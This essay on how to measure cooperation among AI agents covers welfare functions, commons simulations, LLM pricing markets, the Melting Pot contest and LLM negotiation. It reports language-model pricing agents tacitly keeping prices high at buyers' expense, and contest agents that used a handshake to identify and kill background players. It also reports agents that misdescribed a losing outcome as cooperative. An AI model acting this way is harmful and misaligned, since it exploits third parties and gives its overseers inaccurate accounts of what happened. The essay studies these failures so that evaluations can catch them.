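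A designer may want one player's zero to make the whole group's score zero, if a deal that leaves one party with nothing should count as a failure. But an agent can also score zero because its output was badly formatted, and the evaluator then can't tell from the group's score that the other nine players succeeded.

Multiplying the players' gains also gives misleading scores when both players lose. Two players who each finish 3 points below their disagreement values score (−3) × (−3) = 9, the same as two players who each gain 3. The formula works only for outcomes that leave nobody worse off than no agreement, so a benchmark that uses it needs a separate rule for other outcomes.

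### Agents that are fair in different ways

Agents can follow welfare functions too, and two well-meaning agents may follow different ones. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Their simplest example is a variant of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, both get 0.

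The sum is higher for Bach, by 5 to 4, and the minimum is higher for Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. The product is 4 for both, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5. Each of these choices has a respectable principle behind it, but not every efficient outcome does. For example, no impartial welfare function would rank payoffs of (1, 11) above (15, 10), even though player 2 gets slightly more from (1, 11).

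The researchers trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning to play a repeated version of this game and three others. Two of the others were standard social dilemmas, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2 points. The third was a new coin game with a bargaining problem. Two coins appear at a time. The players can collect the joint coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one player more than the other. The solo coin can be collected only by the player of the matching colour. Always taking the joint coin gives the highest total, but an agent that dislikes inequality will want the player who gains less from it to take a solo coin now and then.

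One of the training methods was a form of tit-for-tat for complex games. Each agent learned one policy that maximised a welfare function and another that punished its partner, and it switched to punishment when it detected a defection. For some agents the welfare function was the sum of the players' rewards, and for others it was that sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards. The researchers then paired agents with partners they had trained with and with partners that had trained separately.

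Each pair's score measured how far it got from disagreement towards the best possible result, using whichever welfare function in the experiment gave the higher score. Following either welfare function therefore could not count as a mistake.

In the two social dilemmas, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together when both followed the same welfare function, and much worse when they followed different ones. In the new coin game, two separately trained agents that maximised the sum scored 0.82, and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. When a sum-maximiser played the first role and an inequality-averse agent played the second, they scored 0.12.

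But with the roles swapped, the same two kinds of agent scored 0.92, probably because one role gains more from the joint coin. An inequality-averse agent in the worse role takes extra coins, and its partner treats this as cheating and punishes it. In the better role, the inequality-averse agent is willing to give up coins, but its partner never demands them. Stastny and colleagues found agents punishing partners that were only following a different impartial principle. Agents in the concert game did not punish each other, but they had no way to react to the disagreement.

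Agents that could switch between the two welfare functions did much better. Making the second player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91. The drawback is that a flexible agent adopts the welfare function of an inflexible partner, so it ends up playing for equal outcomes if its partner accepts only those.

These were small games in which each agent knew its partner's rewards. In the concert game, the researchers also discarded training runs in which an agent meant to maximise the sum had learned the equal outcome instead. The results show that normative disagreement can make cooperation fail between agents that each cooperate well with agents like themselves, but they give little idea of how often this would happen between systems built by different companies.

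Language models may have such leanings without anyone choosing them. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a model repeatedly hands out work to a community and is scored on both the return on that work and how evenly the model divides it. Many models strongly favoured efficiency over fairness. GPT-5-High ranked second on a general chatbot leaderboard but 20th on this benchmark.

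The concert game also shows how a single welfare function can misjudge a pair. Two agents that always choose Bach get 100% of the best possible sum but only 50% of the best possible minimum. Two that always choose Stravinsky get 80% of the best sum and 100% of the best minimum. An evaluator who used only the sum or only the minimum would report that one of the pairs had partly failed to cooperate, although both coordinated perfectly.

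### Equality, survival and other measures

Many researchers avoid committing to one welfare function by reporting several measures side by side. The practice is common in commons games, where players harvest a shared resource that grows back unless they take too much. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number could adequately describe a group in such a game, and proposed four:

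- Efficiency is the total reward.
- Equality is 1 − (the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of players) ÷ (2N × total reward), where Rᵢ is player i's reward and N is the number of players.
- Sustainability is the average time at which players collect rewards, so it is higher when the resource lasts.
- Peace is the average number of players still in the game, since players could knock each other out for 25 steps with a "time-out beam".

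In the earlier example, outcome A has an equality score of 0.59 and outcome B has a score of 1. If one of N players takes everything, the score is 1/N rather than 0, so a group of two can never score below 0.5. The score is also meaningful only if the players' points are comparable, because dividing player 1's payoff by ten makes A look perfectly equal.

Perolat and colleagues trained 12 agents to collect apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby. The agents first learned to harvest so quickly that they stripped the orchard, and total reward fell to less than half its starting level. Then they learned to knock each other out. This left fewer agents harvesting at any one time, so efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, while peace declined steadily. An evaluator would conclude that the group was becoming more cooperative or less cooperative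 depending on which measure came first in the report.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to language models with GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). In one version, five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month (10 tons each) forever. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. The other versions replace fish with pasture and clean water but work the same way. The table gives averages over all three versions for some of the models, which are now old.

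| Model | Months survived, of 12 | Gain per agent | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 66.0 | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.9 | 58.5 | 91.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 4.5 | 36.3 | 89.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.1 | 20.3 | 91.2% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 20.0 | 57.3% | 20.0% |

GPT-3.5's agents usually emptied the lake in the first month and got about 20 tons each, a sixth of the 120 they could have had. They shared this small catch about as equally as Claude 3 Opus's agents shared a much larger one, so equality is informative here only when considered alongside the gain.

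Over-usage is harder to interpret. Llama 3 8B never survived past the first month, yet its over-usage was about the same as Claude 3 Opus's and less than half of Qwen-110B's. In Piatti and colleagues' formula, an action counts as over-usage only if one agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably take. If five agents each took 20 tons from a full lake, they would empty it, but none of their actions would count as over-usage.

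Some later researchers have merged the measures again. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage into one weighted score, with the most weight on survival and low over-usage. Survival time and survival rate both measure whether the resource lasted, so the score counts nearly the same fact twice.

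A measure can also change meaning when researchers apply it to a new game. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted GovSim for four agents who share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Each agent receives a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool. Taking $3 therefore earns the taker $1 but lowers each agent's share of the remainder by $0.75, so the taker gains a net $0.25 and the group loses $2. A group earns the highest possible total, $1,440, by never taking anything.

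Borah kept GovSim's efficiency measure, which divides the total taken by the most the group could take sustainably, in this case $720. In GovSim, harvesting is the only way to earn anything, so the measure tracks welfare. In the new game, it rises as welfare falls. As long as the pool refills completely every round,

total payoff = 1,440 − ⅔ × total taken.

GPT-4o's groups had an efficiency of 0.809, which means they took about $582. The formula then gives a payoff of $1,052, exactly what Borah reports. GPT-5's groups had the maximum efficiency of 1.000 but a payoff of $925. Both models survived all 12 rounds in every run, so they differ only on the other two measures: GPT-4o cooperated better by total payoff, but GPT-5 did by efficiency.

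The same problem affects comparisons between versions of the game. In one version, a "king" moves last and can take everything the others leave. GPT-4o's groups still survived every time, but their total payoff fell from $1,052 to $953 even as their efficiency rose from 0.809 to 0.966. An evaluator who relied on efficiency would conclude that the king improved the outcome.

### Counting the buyers

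Every measure so far covers only the players. In a market game, the players are usually the sellers, and the buyers are part of the environment. If the sellers keep prices high together, they raise their joint payoff at the buyers' expense, much as the Southampton programs raised their leader's score at the expense of other entrants.

Language models can keep prices high without any instruction to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could not communicate and were told to maximise long-run profit. They soon charged more than the single-round Nash equilibrium price. Prices were higher when the prompt repeated the importance of profit than when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents also raised their prices when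 the researchers replaced the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war.

The size of this effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the two prompts. But with the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price was below the Nash price.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a similar market and ran 11 combinations of small models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek 20 times each. At the Nash price of 1.33, each firm earns 0.08 per period. At 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. Among the sellers, then, a firm cooperates by holding its price at 2.05 instead of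 undercutting the others for its own gain.

Lee measures the result with a standard index:

(average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (joint-maximum profit − Nash profit).

By the same arithmetic, the four players in the public goods round achieved 75% of their largest possible gain. This percentage measures cooperation in that game, but economists who apply it to a market call it a collusion index. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 92%, the highest of the 11.

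To include the buyers, an evaluator can add consumer surplus, which is how much more buyers value their purchases than they pay for them. In Lee's market it is

0.25 × ln(1 + the sum of e^((2 − price) ÷ 0.25) over the four sellers).

Lee reports consumer surplus and the sellers' combined profit separately. The last column adds them.

| Sellers | Sellers' profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
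| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.764 | 0.353 | 1.117 |
| Four Claude | 0.706 | 0.499 | 1.205 |
| Four Gemini | 0.673 | 0.235 | 0.908 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.439 | 0.861 | 1.300 |
| One of each | 0.335 | 0.978 | 1.313 |
| Four GPT | 0.255 | 0.290 | 0.545 |

The Gemini and Claude market ranks first of the 11 by sellers' profit and eighth by the total, while the market with one seller of each kind ranks eighth by profit and first by the total. The latter's lead over the DeepSeek market is too small to mean much, but its total exceeds the Gemini and Claude market's by more than the difference between the totals under Nash pricing (about 1.35) and joint-maximum pricing (about 1.16).

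Sellers can earn low profits without competing. The GPT sellers' prices drifted to an average of 2.62, so high that many buyers left, and sellers and buyers both did badly.

Including the buyers also means choosing a welfare function again. Suppose an evaluator treats all buyers as one player and all sellers as another, with disagreement values of zero for no trade. Across Lee's 11 markets, the sum of the two players' welfare is highest with one seller of each kind. The product is highest with two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers, and the minimum is highest with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers. The product and the minimum favour an even split between the two sides, which is a debatable goal when one side is a few firms and the other is all their customers.

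In some markets, total welfare doesn't reflect the harm from high prices, even when it includes the buyers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the demand. Buyers purchase the same amount at any permitted price, so a higher price only moves money from them to the seller, and total welfare stays constant. Some of the language-model agents kept prices well above the competitive level. An evaluator would have to report the buyers' share separately to show the harm to them.

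The agents' own descriptions are no better a guide to whether they cooperated. Lee reports that in four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the agents described the outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium. All four firms in these markets had stayed at their opening price of 3.00, far above the price that would have maximised their joint profit. Each earned less than half of what it would have at the Nash price, and buyers did worse than under a cartel.

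## Choosing whose return counts and who the partners are

The buyers in Lee's markets were easy to leave out of the score because they were not players. An evaluator can also leave out some of the players. The main score in Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests from DeepMind, covers only the agents under test by design. The other players serve as partners and opponents. An agent can therefore sometimes raise its score at the other players' expense.

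### Residents and visitors

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, set out to test whether agents can get along with strangers. In their example, a company that makes self-driving cars can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to cope with unfamiliar drivers either way, and traffic should still flow if every car drives as they do.

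A Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game world, including its map, objects and rules, and the background population is a set of ready-made players. The agents under test, called focal players, can practise in the substrate for as long as their developers like, but they don't meet the background players until the test.

A scenario is in resident mode if focal players outnumber background players, and in visitor mode if they are outnumbered. In the game Clean Up, for example, seven players eat apples from an orchard that stops producing when a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone but takes the cleaner away from the apples. One resident scenario puts four focal players with three background players that never clean, while one visitor scenario puts three focal players with four background players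 that do little except clean.

The researchers trained most background players by rewarding a particular behaviour. For more complex characters, such as one that cleans only when others are cleaning, they combined several trained behaviours with a short script. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The language-model contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* uses the same design. Researchers also still build partners by hand. *PopGen* (2026), for instance, tests agents in a cooking game with a partner that only fetches onions and fills the pot.

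### Three returns from one orchard

A player's return is the total reward it collects in a game. Melting Pot's main score is the focal per-capita return:

sum of the focal players' returns ÷ number of focal players.

Leibo and colleagues wanted one clear number for comparing training methods across the whole suite, which includes competitive games. The total return of all players can't be used for this because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. In King of the Hill, for example, two teams of four fight for control of a small area. Against one set of opponents, focal teams trained with the V-MPO method averaged 628 points per player and those trained with A3C averaged −895, but the total return of all players was zero in both cases.

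Total return can also reward an agent for letting others exploit it. In Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. A player who meets a defector therefore raises the total from 2 to 4 by cooperating, but lowers its own score from 1 to 0.

The background per-capita return is the same average for the background players. Leibo and colleagues propose it as a secondary measure, since harm to these players may indicate how the agents would affect people. An evaluator can detect harm only by comparing this return with what the background players earn alongside other agents.

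A simplified orchard shows how the three returns can differ. Six players pick apples, and if they all pick moderately, each ends up with 15. Each extra apple that someone picks early prevents two later apples from growing, which the six would have shared equally. The picker therefore gains one apple, and every player, including the picker, loses a third of an apple. Suppose each focal player picks six extra apples and the background players still pick moderately.

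| Greedy focal players | Focal return | Background return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| 2 of 6 (visitor mode) | 17 | 11 | 78 |
| 4 of 6 (resident mode) | 13 | 7 | 66 |
| 6 of 6 | 9 | – | 54 |

Two greedy visitors pick 12 extra apples between them, and every player loses four as a result. Each visitor finishes with 15 + 6 − 4 = 17, a higher focal return than moderate visitors get, although the group as a whole loses 12 apples. Four greedy residents do worse than moderate ones because they suffer most of the loss themselves. With these numbers, greed raises the focal return only if focal players make up less than half of the group.

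Testing agents as both visitors and residents helps, because greedy agents then average 15, no better than moderate agents. But agents that could tell which test they were in might be greedy as visitors and moderate as residents, and would average 16.

### Doing well at home and badly abroad

Self-play is a game among copies of one agent, and cross-play is a game among different agents. Leibo and colleagues' 2021 results show how poorly self-play can predict cross-play. The agents they tested are now far out of date, but the pattern is still useful. Each selfish agent learned to maximise its own reward, while prosocial agents learned to maximise the group's average reward. The table gives focal returns for A3C agents in the prisoner's dilemma and V-MPO agents in Commons Harvest, an orchard game with 16 players.

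| Game and partners | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, with the agents they trained with | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, visiting unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, visiting "grim reciprocators" | 52.3 | 8.7 |
| Orchard, with the agents they trained with | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Orchard, with two strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Orchard, with six strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |

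In the prisoner's dilemma, the prosocial agents earned nearly three times as much as the selfish ones when they played among themselves, but much less when they visited strangers. Grim reciprocators cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, then try to defect against everyone for the rest of the game. Leibo and colleagues expected a visitor to these players to do best by cooperating until near the end. Yet the selfish agents earned six times as much as the prosocial ones when visiting them, even though their low score among themselves suggests that they mostly defected. This may be partly because, in this version of the game, whoever gets less from an encounter normally leaves for 200 of the 1,000 steps, while a successful defector stays and can meet someone else.

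Players destroy a patch if they pick every apple in it, as in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. The strangers harvest too much and knock other players out of the game. Prosocial agents did very well without the strangers, but no longer benefited from their own restraint when six strangers were present. GPT-4's agents were similarly vulnerable in Welfare Diplomacy, where an exploiter could take advantage of neighbours that had disarmed. The selfish agents stripped the orchard whoever was there. Agents that moved at random scored 30.0 among themselves, nearly twice as much as the selfish ones, probably because they failed to pick every apple.

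In some scenarios, the focal return mostly measures the partners' skill. Selfish V-MPO agents scored zero in Clean Up when they played among themselves, because hardly anyone cleaned the river, but 280.5 when they joined players that cleaned it for them. In one cooking game, no group of agents scored on its own. A single A3C agent scored 211.7 when it joined three competent background cooks, and an agent that moved at random scored 198.6 with them. Agapiou and colleagues later found a cooking scenario in which the random agent beat every trained one because it stayed out of the way.

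Even the home score depends on who the other players are. Leibo and colleagues use "self-play" to mean a game among separate agents that trained together and may have learned to divide up the work. They therefore added a test in which every player is a copy of the same agent. In a game about running chemical reactions, one group scored 237.9 when all its members played and 1.5 when copies of a single member filled every place.

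The 2021 figures come from a single training run per method and game, so individual comparisons may not be reliable. Agapiou and colleagues ran three, and prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones on average, but this time they did best in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In 2021, background players earned more on average alongside prosocial agents, even though those agents had lower average scores themselves.

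### The 2023 contest

Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind used Melting Pot for a public contest in 2023. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, told entrants that success required "true cooperative intelligence". According to the NeurIPS event page, *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers wanted to see how current definitions of cooperative intelligence would influence the submitted solutions.

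*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which tested their agents in 51 scenarios that the teams had not been able to inspect. Eight teams beat the best of the earlier baseline agents. The scenarios used four substrates: the prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, a berry-planting game and Territory, in which players claim walls for reward.

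All four games are general-sum, so the argument that total return is always zero did not apply. Trivedi and colleagues use the sum of all players' returns to define cooperative behaviour, but they ranked the teams by focal per-capita return.

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of fixed rules for each game instead of training agents. In Territory, its agents began with a prearranged sequence of turns and beam shots, so any neighbour that did not do the same had to be a background player. The agents later broke through walls to claim more territory and tried to shoot any background players they could reach. Players eliminated in this game do not return. The Southampton programs had used a similar secret handshake in 2004.

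In Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma, players collect red tokens to defect and green ones to cooperate. Marlshmallows' agents went for red and collected green only when no red was in sight. They were more helpful in Clean Up, where they lined up against a wall, the two closest to the water became cleaners, and the rest picked apples. A cleaner could stop if it saw enough other players in the river.

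Trivedi and colleagues examined the top 12 entries and found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns. The problem was worst among entries with hand-written rules. One video shows two focal agents killing the only background player and then sharing the territory. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered what programmers might do. They concluded that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged such behaviour better than one. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and very badly in others.

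### Inferring abilities from scores

An overall score doesn't show what an entry was good at. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Beyond the high score*, where they analysed the final results in four steps using a statistical method called Measurement Layouts. All five researchers had also worked on the contest report, so this was not an outside review.

1. They labelled each scenario with the demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Each demand is either present or absent.
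2. They assumed that each entry has an unknown ability for every demand, and an unknown "base chance" for when a demand is absent. All these values lie between 0 and 1.
3. They predicted an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying one number per demand: the entry's ability if the demand is present, and its base chance if not.
4. They used Bayesian inference to estimate the abilities and base chance that best explain the entry's actual scores, which they had rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

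The table compares the winning team's best entry with a lower-scoring entry from Team 4. If the model is right, there is a 94% probability that the true value lies in the bracketed range.

| | Winning entry | Team 4 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 (0.83–0.84) | 0.806 (0.80–0.81) |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 (0.38–0.45) | 0.834 (0.76–0.91) |
| Convention following | 0.570 (0.52–0.62) | 0.698 (0.62–0.77) |
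| Playing as a visitor | 0.974 (0.93–1.00) | 0.518 (0.46–0.58) |
| Teaching | 0.767 (0.61–0.93) | 0.633 (0.51–0.77) |

The final model uses seven demands. In a scenario with none of them, the winner's predicted score is the product of seven factors, each 0.837, or 0.29, and the Team 4 entry's is 0.22. If reciprocity is the only demand, one of the seven factors changes for each entry. The winner's predicted score falls to 0.14, while the Team 4 entry's rises slightly to 0.23.

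High-scoring entries generally had higher base chances. For example, one from Team 2 had a base chance of 0.853, compared with 0.743 for a low-scoring entry from Team 11. Multiplied over seven demands, these give predicted scores of 0.33 and 0.13. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. They found high base chances among entries that used machine learning as well as those with hand-written rules.

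Part of this finding follows from the method. Many of the demands appear in only a few scenarios, so most of the calculations use the base chance, which tends to be high for an entry that scores well overall, whatever the reason. The result for reciprocity is more informative because the two entries' ranges are far apart and the entry with the lower overall score did better.

The labels are also a weak point. Three of the original 16 were exact duplicates. For example, "partner choice" and "ostracism" applied to the same scenarios as "time pressure". The researchers also dropped any demand that was not associated with lower scores, because a demand is supposed to make a scenario harder. A scenario with none of the remaining seven might still call for cooperation that a discarded label described. The seven are also not all prosocial. "Visitor" only means that strangers outnumber the focal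 players, which can be when greed is most rewarded, as the orchard example shows. The winner's 0.974 for playing as a visitor is therefore not evidence that it behaved prosocially.

Tešić and colleagues left several entries out of their comparison of abilities because the labels explained little of the variation in those entries' scores. Their model also did not include which game an entry was playing. The winner had separate rules for each game, so its low estimate for reciprocity could partly reflect bad rules for the prisoner's dilemma, where Trivedi and colleagues had already found it weak. The background players' low returns and the winner's description of its rules are more direct evidence that a team could come first without treating strangers well.

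### Can the scenario force agents to cooperate?

The organisers had an answer to the objection that focal return ignores the other players. They define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", and chose scenarios in which an agent can do both. If an agent can earn a high return in a scenario only by cooperating, an evaluator doesn't need to measure the other players' returns.

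In some scenarios, prosocial agents scored higher than selfish ones. In 2021, when four focal players shared Clean Up with three free-riders, every selfish group scored zero, as did an "exploiter", an agent trained in that scenario to maximise its own reward. Prosocial groups scored between 3.5 and 28.4. In another scenario, six focal players joined one player that cleaned only if somebody else did. Prosocial V-MPO agents scored 250.5, compared with 65.8 for selfish ones and 160.3 for the exploiter. Focal players were the majority in both scenarios, so they suffered most from a dirty river.

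But even when agents can do well by cooperating, they may not have to cooperate to do well. In one of the contest's practice scenarios, visitors play the prisoner's dilemma with unconditional cooperators. A visitor who cooperates and its partner each get 3 points per encounter, which satisfies the organisers' condition. A visitor who defects gets 4 points and its partner gets none. Leibo and colleagues had described exploiting these players as the objective of a rational visitor. Trivedi and colleagues say that the 51 final scenarios came from the same distribution as the practice ones but varied in the number and type of background players.

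A stricter condition would be that the strategy with the highest focal return must leave the background players no worse off than a cooperative strategy does. The visit to unconditional cooperators would fail immediately. For other scenarios, the organisers could train an exploiter, as Melting Pot's designers already do, and check how the background return changes. This would catch only some bad scenarios, because a trained exploiter may not find the best strategy. In Clean Up, it failed to learn even the benefit of cleaning the river, and in the contest, the most successful strategies for Territory came from people who had read the rules and written a handshake.

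## Scoring a negotiation between language models

The winning agents in Territory could take land from their neighbours by force. A negotiator needs the other side's consent, so an agent that demands too much may get nothing. Which agent ranks higher often depends on whether the score counts those failed talks.

### What there is to divide

Suppose a seller would sell a table for anything above $300, and a buyer would pay anything up to $400. Economists call these limits reservation values. The $100 between them is the surplus, the total the two sides can gain by trading. At a price of $380, the seller gains $80 and the buyer gains $20. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

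An evaluator can score talks like these in at least five ways:

- Agreement rate is the share of talks that end in a deal.
- Share claimed is one side's gain as a fraction of both sides' gains.
- Joint value is the two gains added together.
- Equality is how close the deal comes to giving each side half.
- Satisfaction is how the other side rates the deal or the talks afterwards.

Haggling over a single price is fixed-sum bargaining, because every price between the buyer's and seller's limits produces the same joint value, here $100. The average joint value for the table is therefore the agreement rate multiplied by $100.

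In multi-issue bargaining, the terms of the deal can also change the joint value. Suppose a recruiter and a job candidate are negotiating a salary and a start date. The recruiter gets 20 points for their preferred salary and 60 for their preferred date, while the candidate gets 60 for their preferred salary and 20 for their preferred date.

| Deal | Recruiter | Candidate | Joint value | Recruiter's share |
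|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Candidate gets the salary, recruiter gets the date | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| Recruiter gets 60% of the way on both issues | 48 | 32 | 80 | 60% |
| Recruiter wins both issues | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |

The recruiter gets a larger share in the third deal than in the second but earns 12 fewer points. An evaluator who ranks agents by share alone would prefer the third deal, even though it is worse for both sides.

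The last deal, in which the recruiter wins on every issue, is Pareto-efficient because any change would leave the recruiter worse off. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore reports two distances for each deal, one to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal and one to the deal with the highest Nash welfare. For the recruiter's deal, the first distance would be zero and the second would be large.

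In 2024, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built NegotiationArena, which included both kinds of bargaining. Models haggled over prices, traded resources and divided a shared resource in ultimatum games.

### A tough agent and a mild one

Suppose two agents each bargain many times over a surplus of 100 points. The tough agent reaches a deal in 50% of its negotiations and takes 80 points from each deal. The mild agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and takes 50 points from each.

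| Measure | Tough agent | Mild agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 50% | 90% |
| Own points, closed deals only | 80 | 50 |
| Own points, failures counted as zero | 40 | 45 |
| Counterpart's points, failures counted as zero | 10 | 45 |
| Joint value, failures counted as zero | 50 | 90 |

The tough agent leads by 30 points if the evaluator averages only closed deals, and trails by 5 if failures count as zero. Someone choosing an agent to negotiate for them should use the second average, because they can't know in advance which talks will succeed. The tough agent would lead on that average too if it reached a deal in more than 56.25% of its negotiations.

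Averaging only over closed deals also means comparing agents on different sets of talks. The tough agent may have closed deals mainly with counterparts who conceded easily, in which case its 80 points partly reflect which counterparts were willing to agree.

Equality has the opposite problem because failed talks, which leave both sides with zero, count as perfectly equal. The gap between the two sides is 60 points in the tough agent's deals, but half of its talks failed, so the average gap over all its talks is 30.

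Slow deals can also be worth less than quick ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports the share of the surplus that agents secure, both before and after deducting the cost of delay. If each round of talks took 5% off the remaining surplus, a deal after ten rounds would be worth about 60% of an immediate one.

The mild agent's 90% agreement rate is good only because each of these negotiations had a surplus to divide. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its buyer had hoped to spend $500. An evaluator who counted agreements would record a success. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) screened models with a land sale in which the buyer insisted on full freedom to use the site and the seller insisted on preserving its current use. A model passed only if every trial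 ended without a deal.

### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

The largest test of negotiating styles took its format from Axelrod's tournaments. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The figures below come from the first analysis, which covered about 120,000 negotiations. The version later published in a journal covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

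A second model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest). One researcher checked a subset of the ratings. The satisfaction score came from a questionnaire that the counterpart agent filled in about its experience after each negotiation.

Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated how each outcome changed with the two ratings. The table gives their results for the rental and job negotiations as the difference in outcome between a rating of 0 and a rating of 100. "None" means they found no statistically significant effect.

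| Outcome | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, closed deals | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, closed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | +259 | −61 | None | +41 |
| Joint value | +547 | None | None | −11 |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | +0.6 | None | None | None |

Like the mild agent in the worked example, warm agents earned more when failed negotiations counted and less when only closed deals did. As in that example, the results differ because warmer agents reached agreement more often. The estimated agreement rate rises from about 57% for an agent rated zero on both warmth and dominance to 73% for one with full warmth and no dominance. Dominance had no clear effect on the agreement rate.

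Warmth and dominance have small effects within closed deals. An agent rated zero on both traits would average 1,804 points per deal, and full warmth lowers that by about 3%. Dominance reduces joint value by only 11 points out of roughly 4,300, although Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents earned more at the expense of joint value. Joint value typically varied by only about 2% between closed deals, so these scenarios tested whether agents could reach a deal at all much more than whether they could find good trades.

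Satisfaction also mostly reflected whether there was a deal. Counterparts who reached a deal gave an average rating of about 5.6, however warm the agent was. The agents' ratings correlated moderately with people's (r = 0.54), but they would be a poor way to tell a generous deal from a harsh one. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a study with human negotiators, uses separate questions about satisfaction with the agreement, its fairness to both sides and the process, which would make it easier to see what people were unhappy about.

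In the first analysis, warm agents in the chair negotiation closed more deals and left counterparts more satisfied, but neither warmth nor dominance clearly affected how much value an agent claimed, whether or not the failed talks were included. The claim in MIT Sloan's announcement that warm agents "consistently outperformed" cold ones is too broad for these results.

Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. Coldness may explain this better than dominance. Other agents often walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent rated 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. "Therapist 2.0", rated 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth, was nearly as dominant but did well at both closing deals and claiming value.

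The competition also doesn't show that adding warmth to a prompt would improve it. The two ratings together explain less than 1% of the variation in points between individual negotiations, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other respects. In one of the coldest entries, called "Loser", for example, the agent's instructions were to be the worst negotiator possible. A cleaner test would add warm instructions to some copies of a prompt and leave the rest unchanged.

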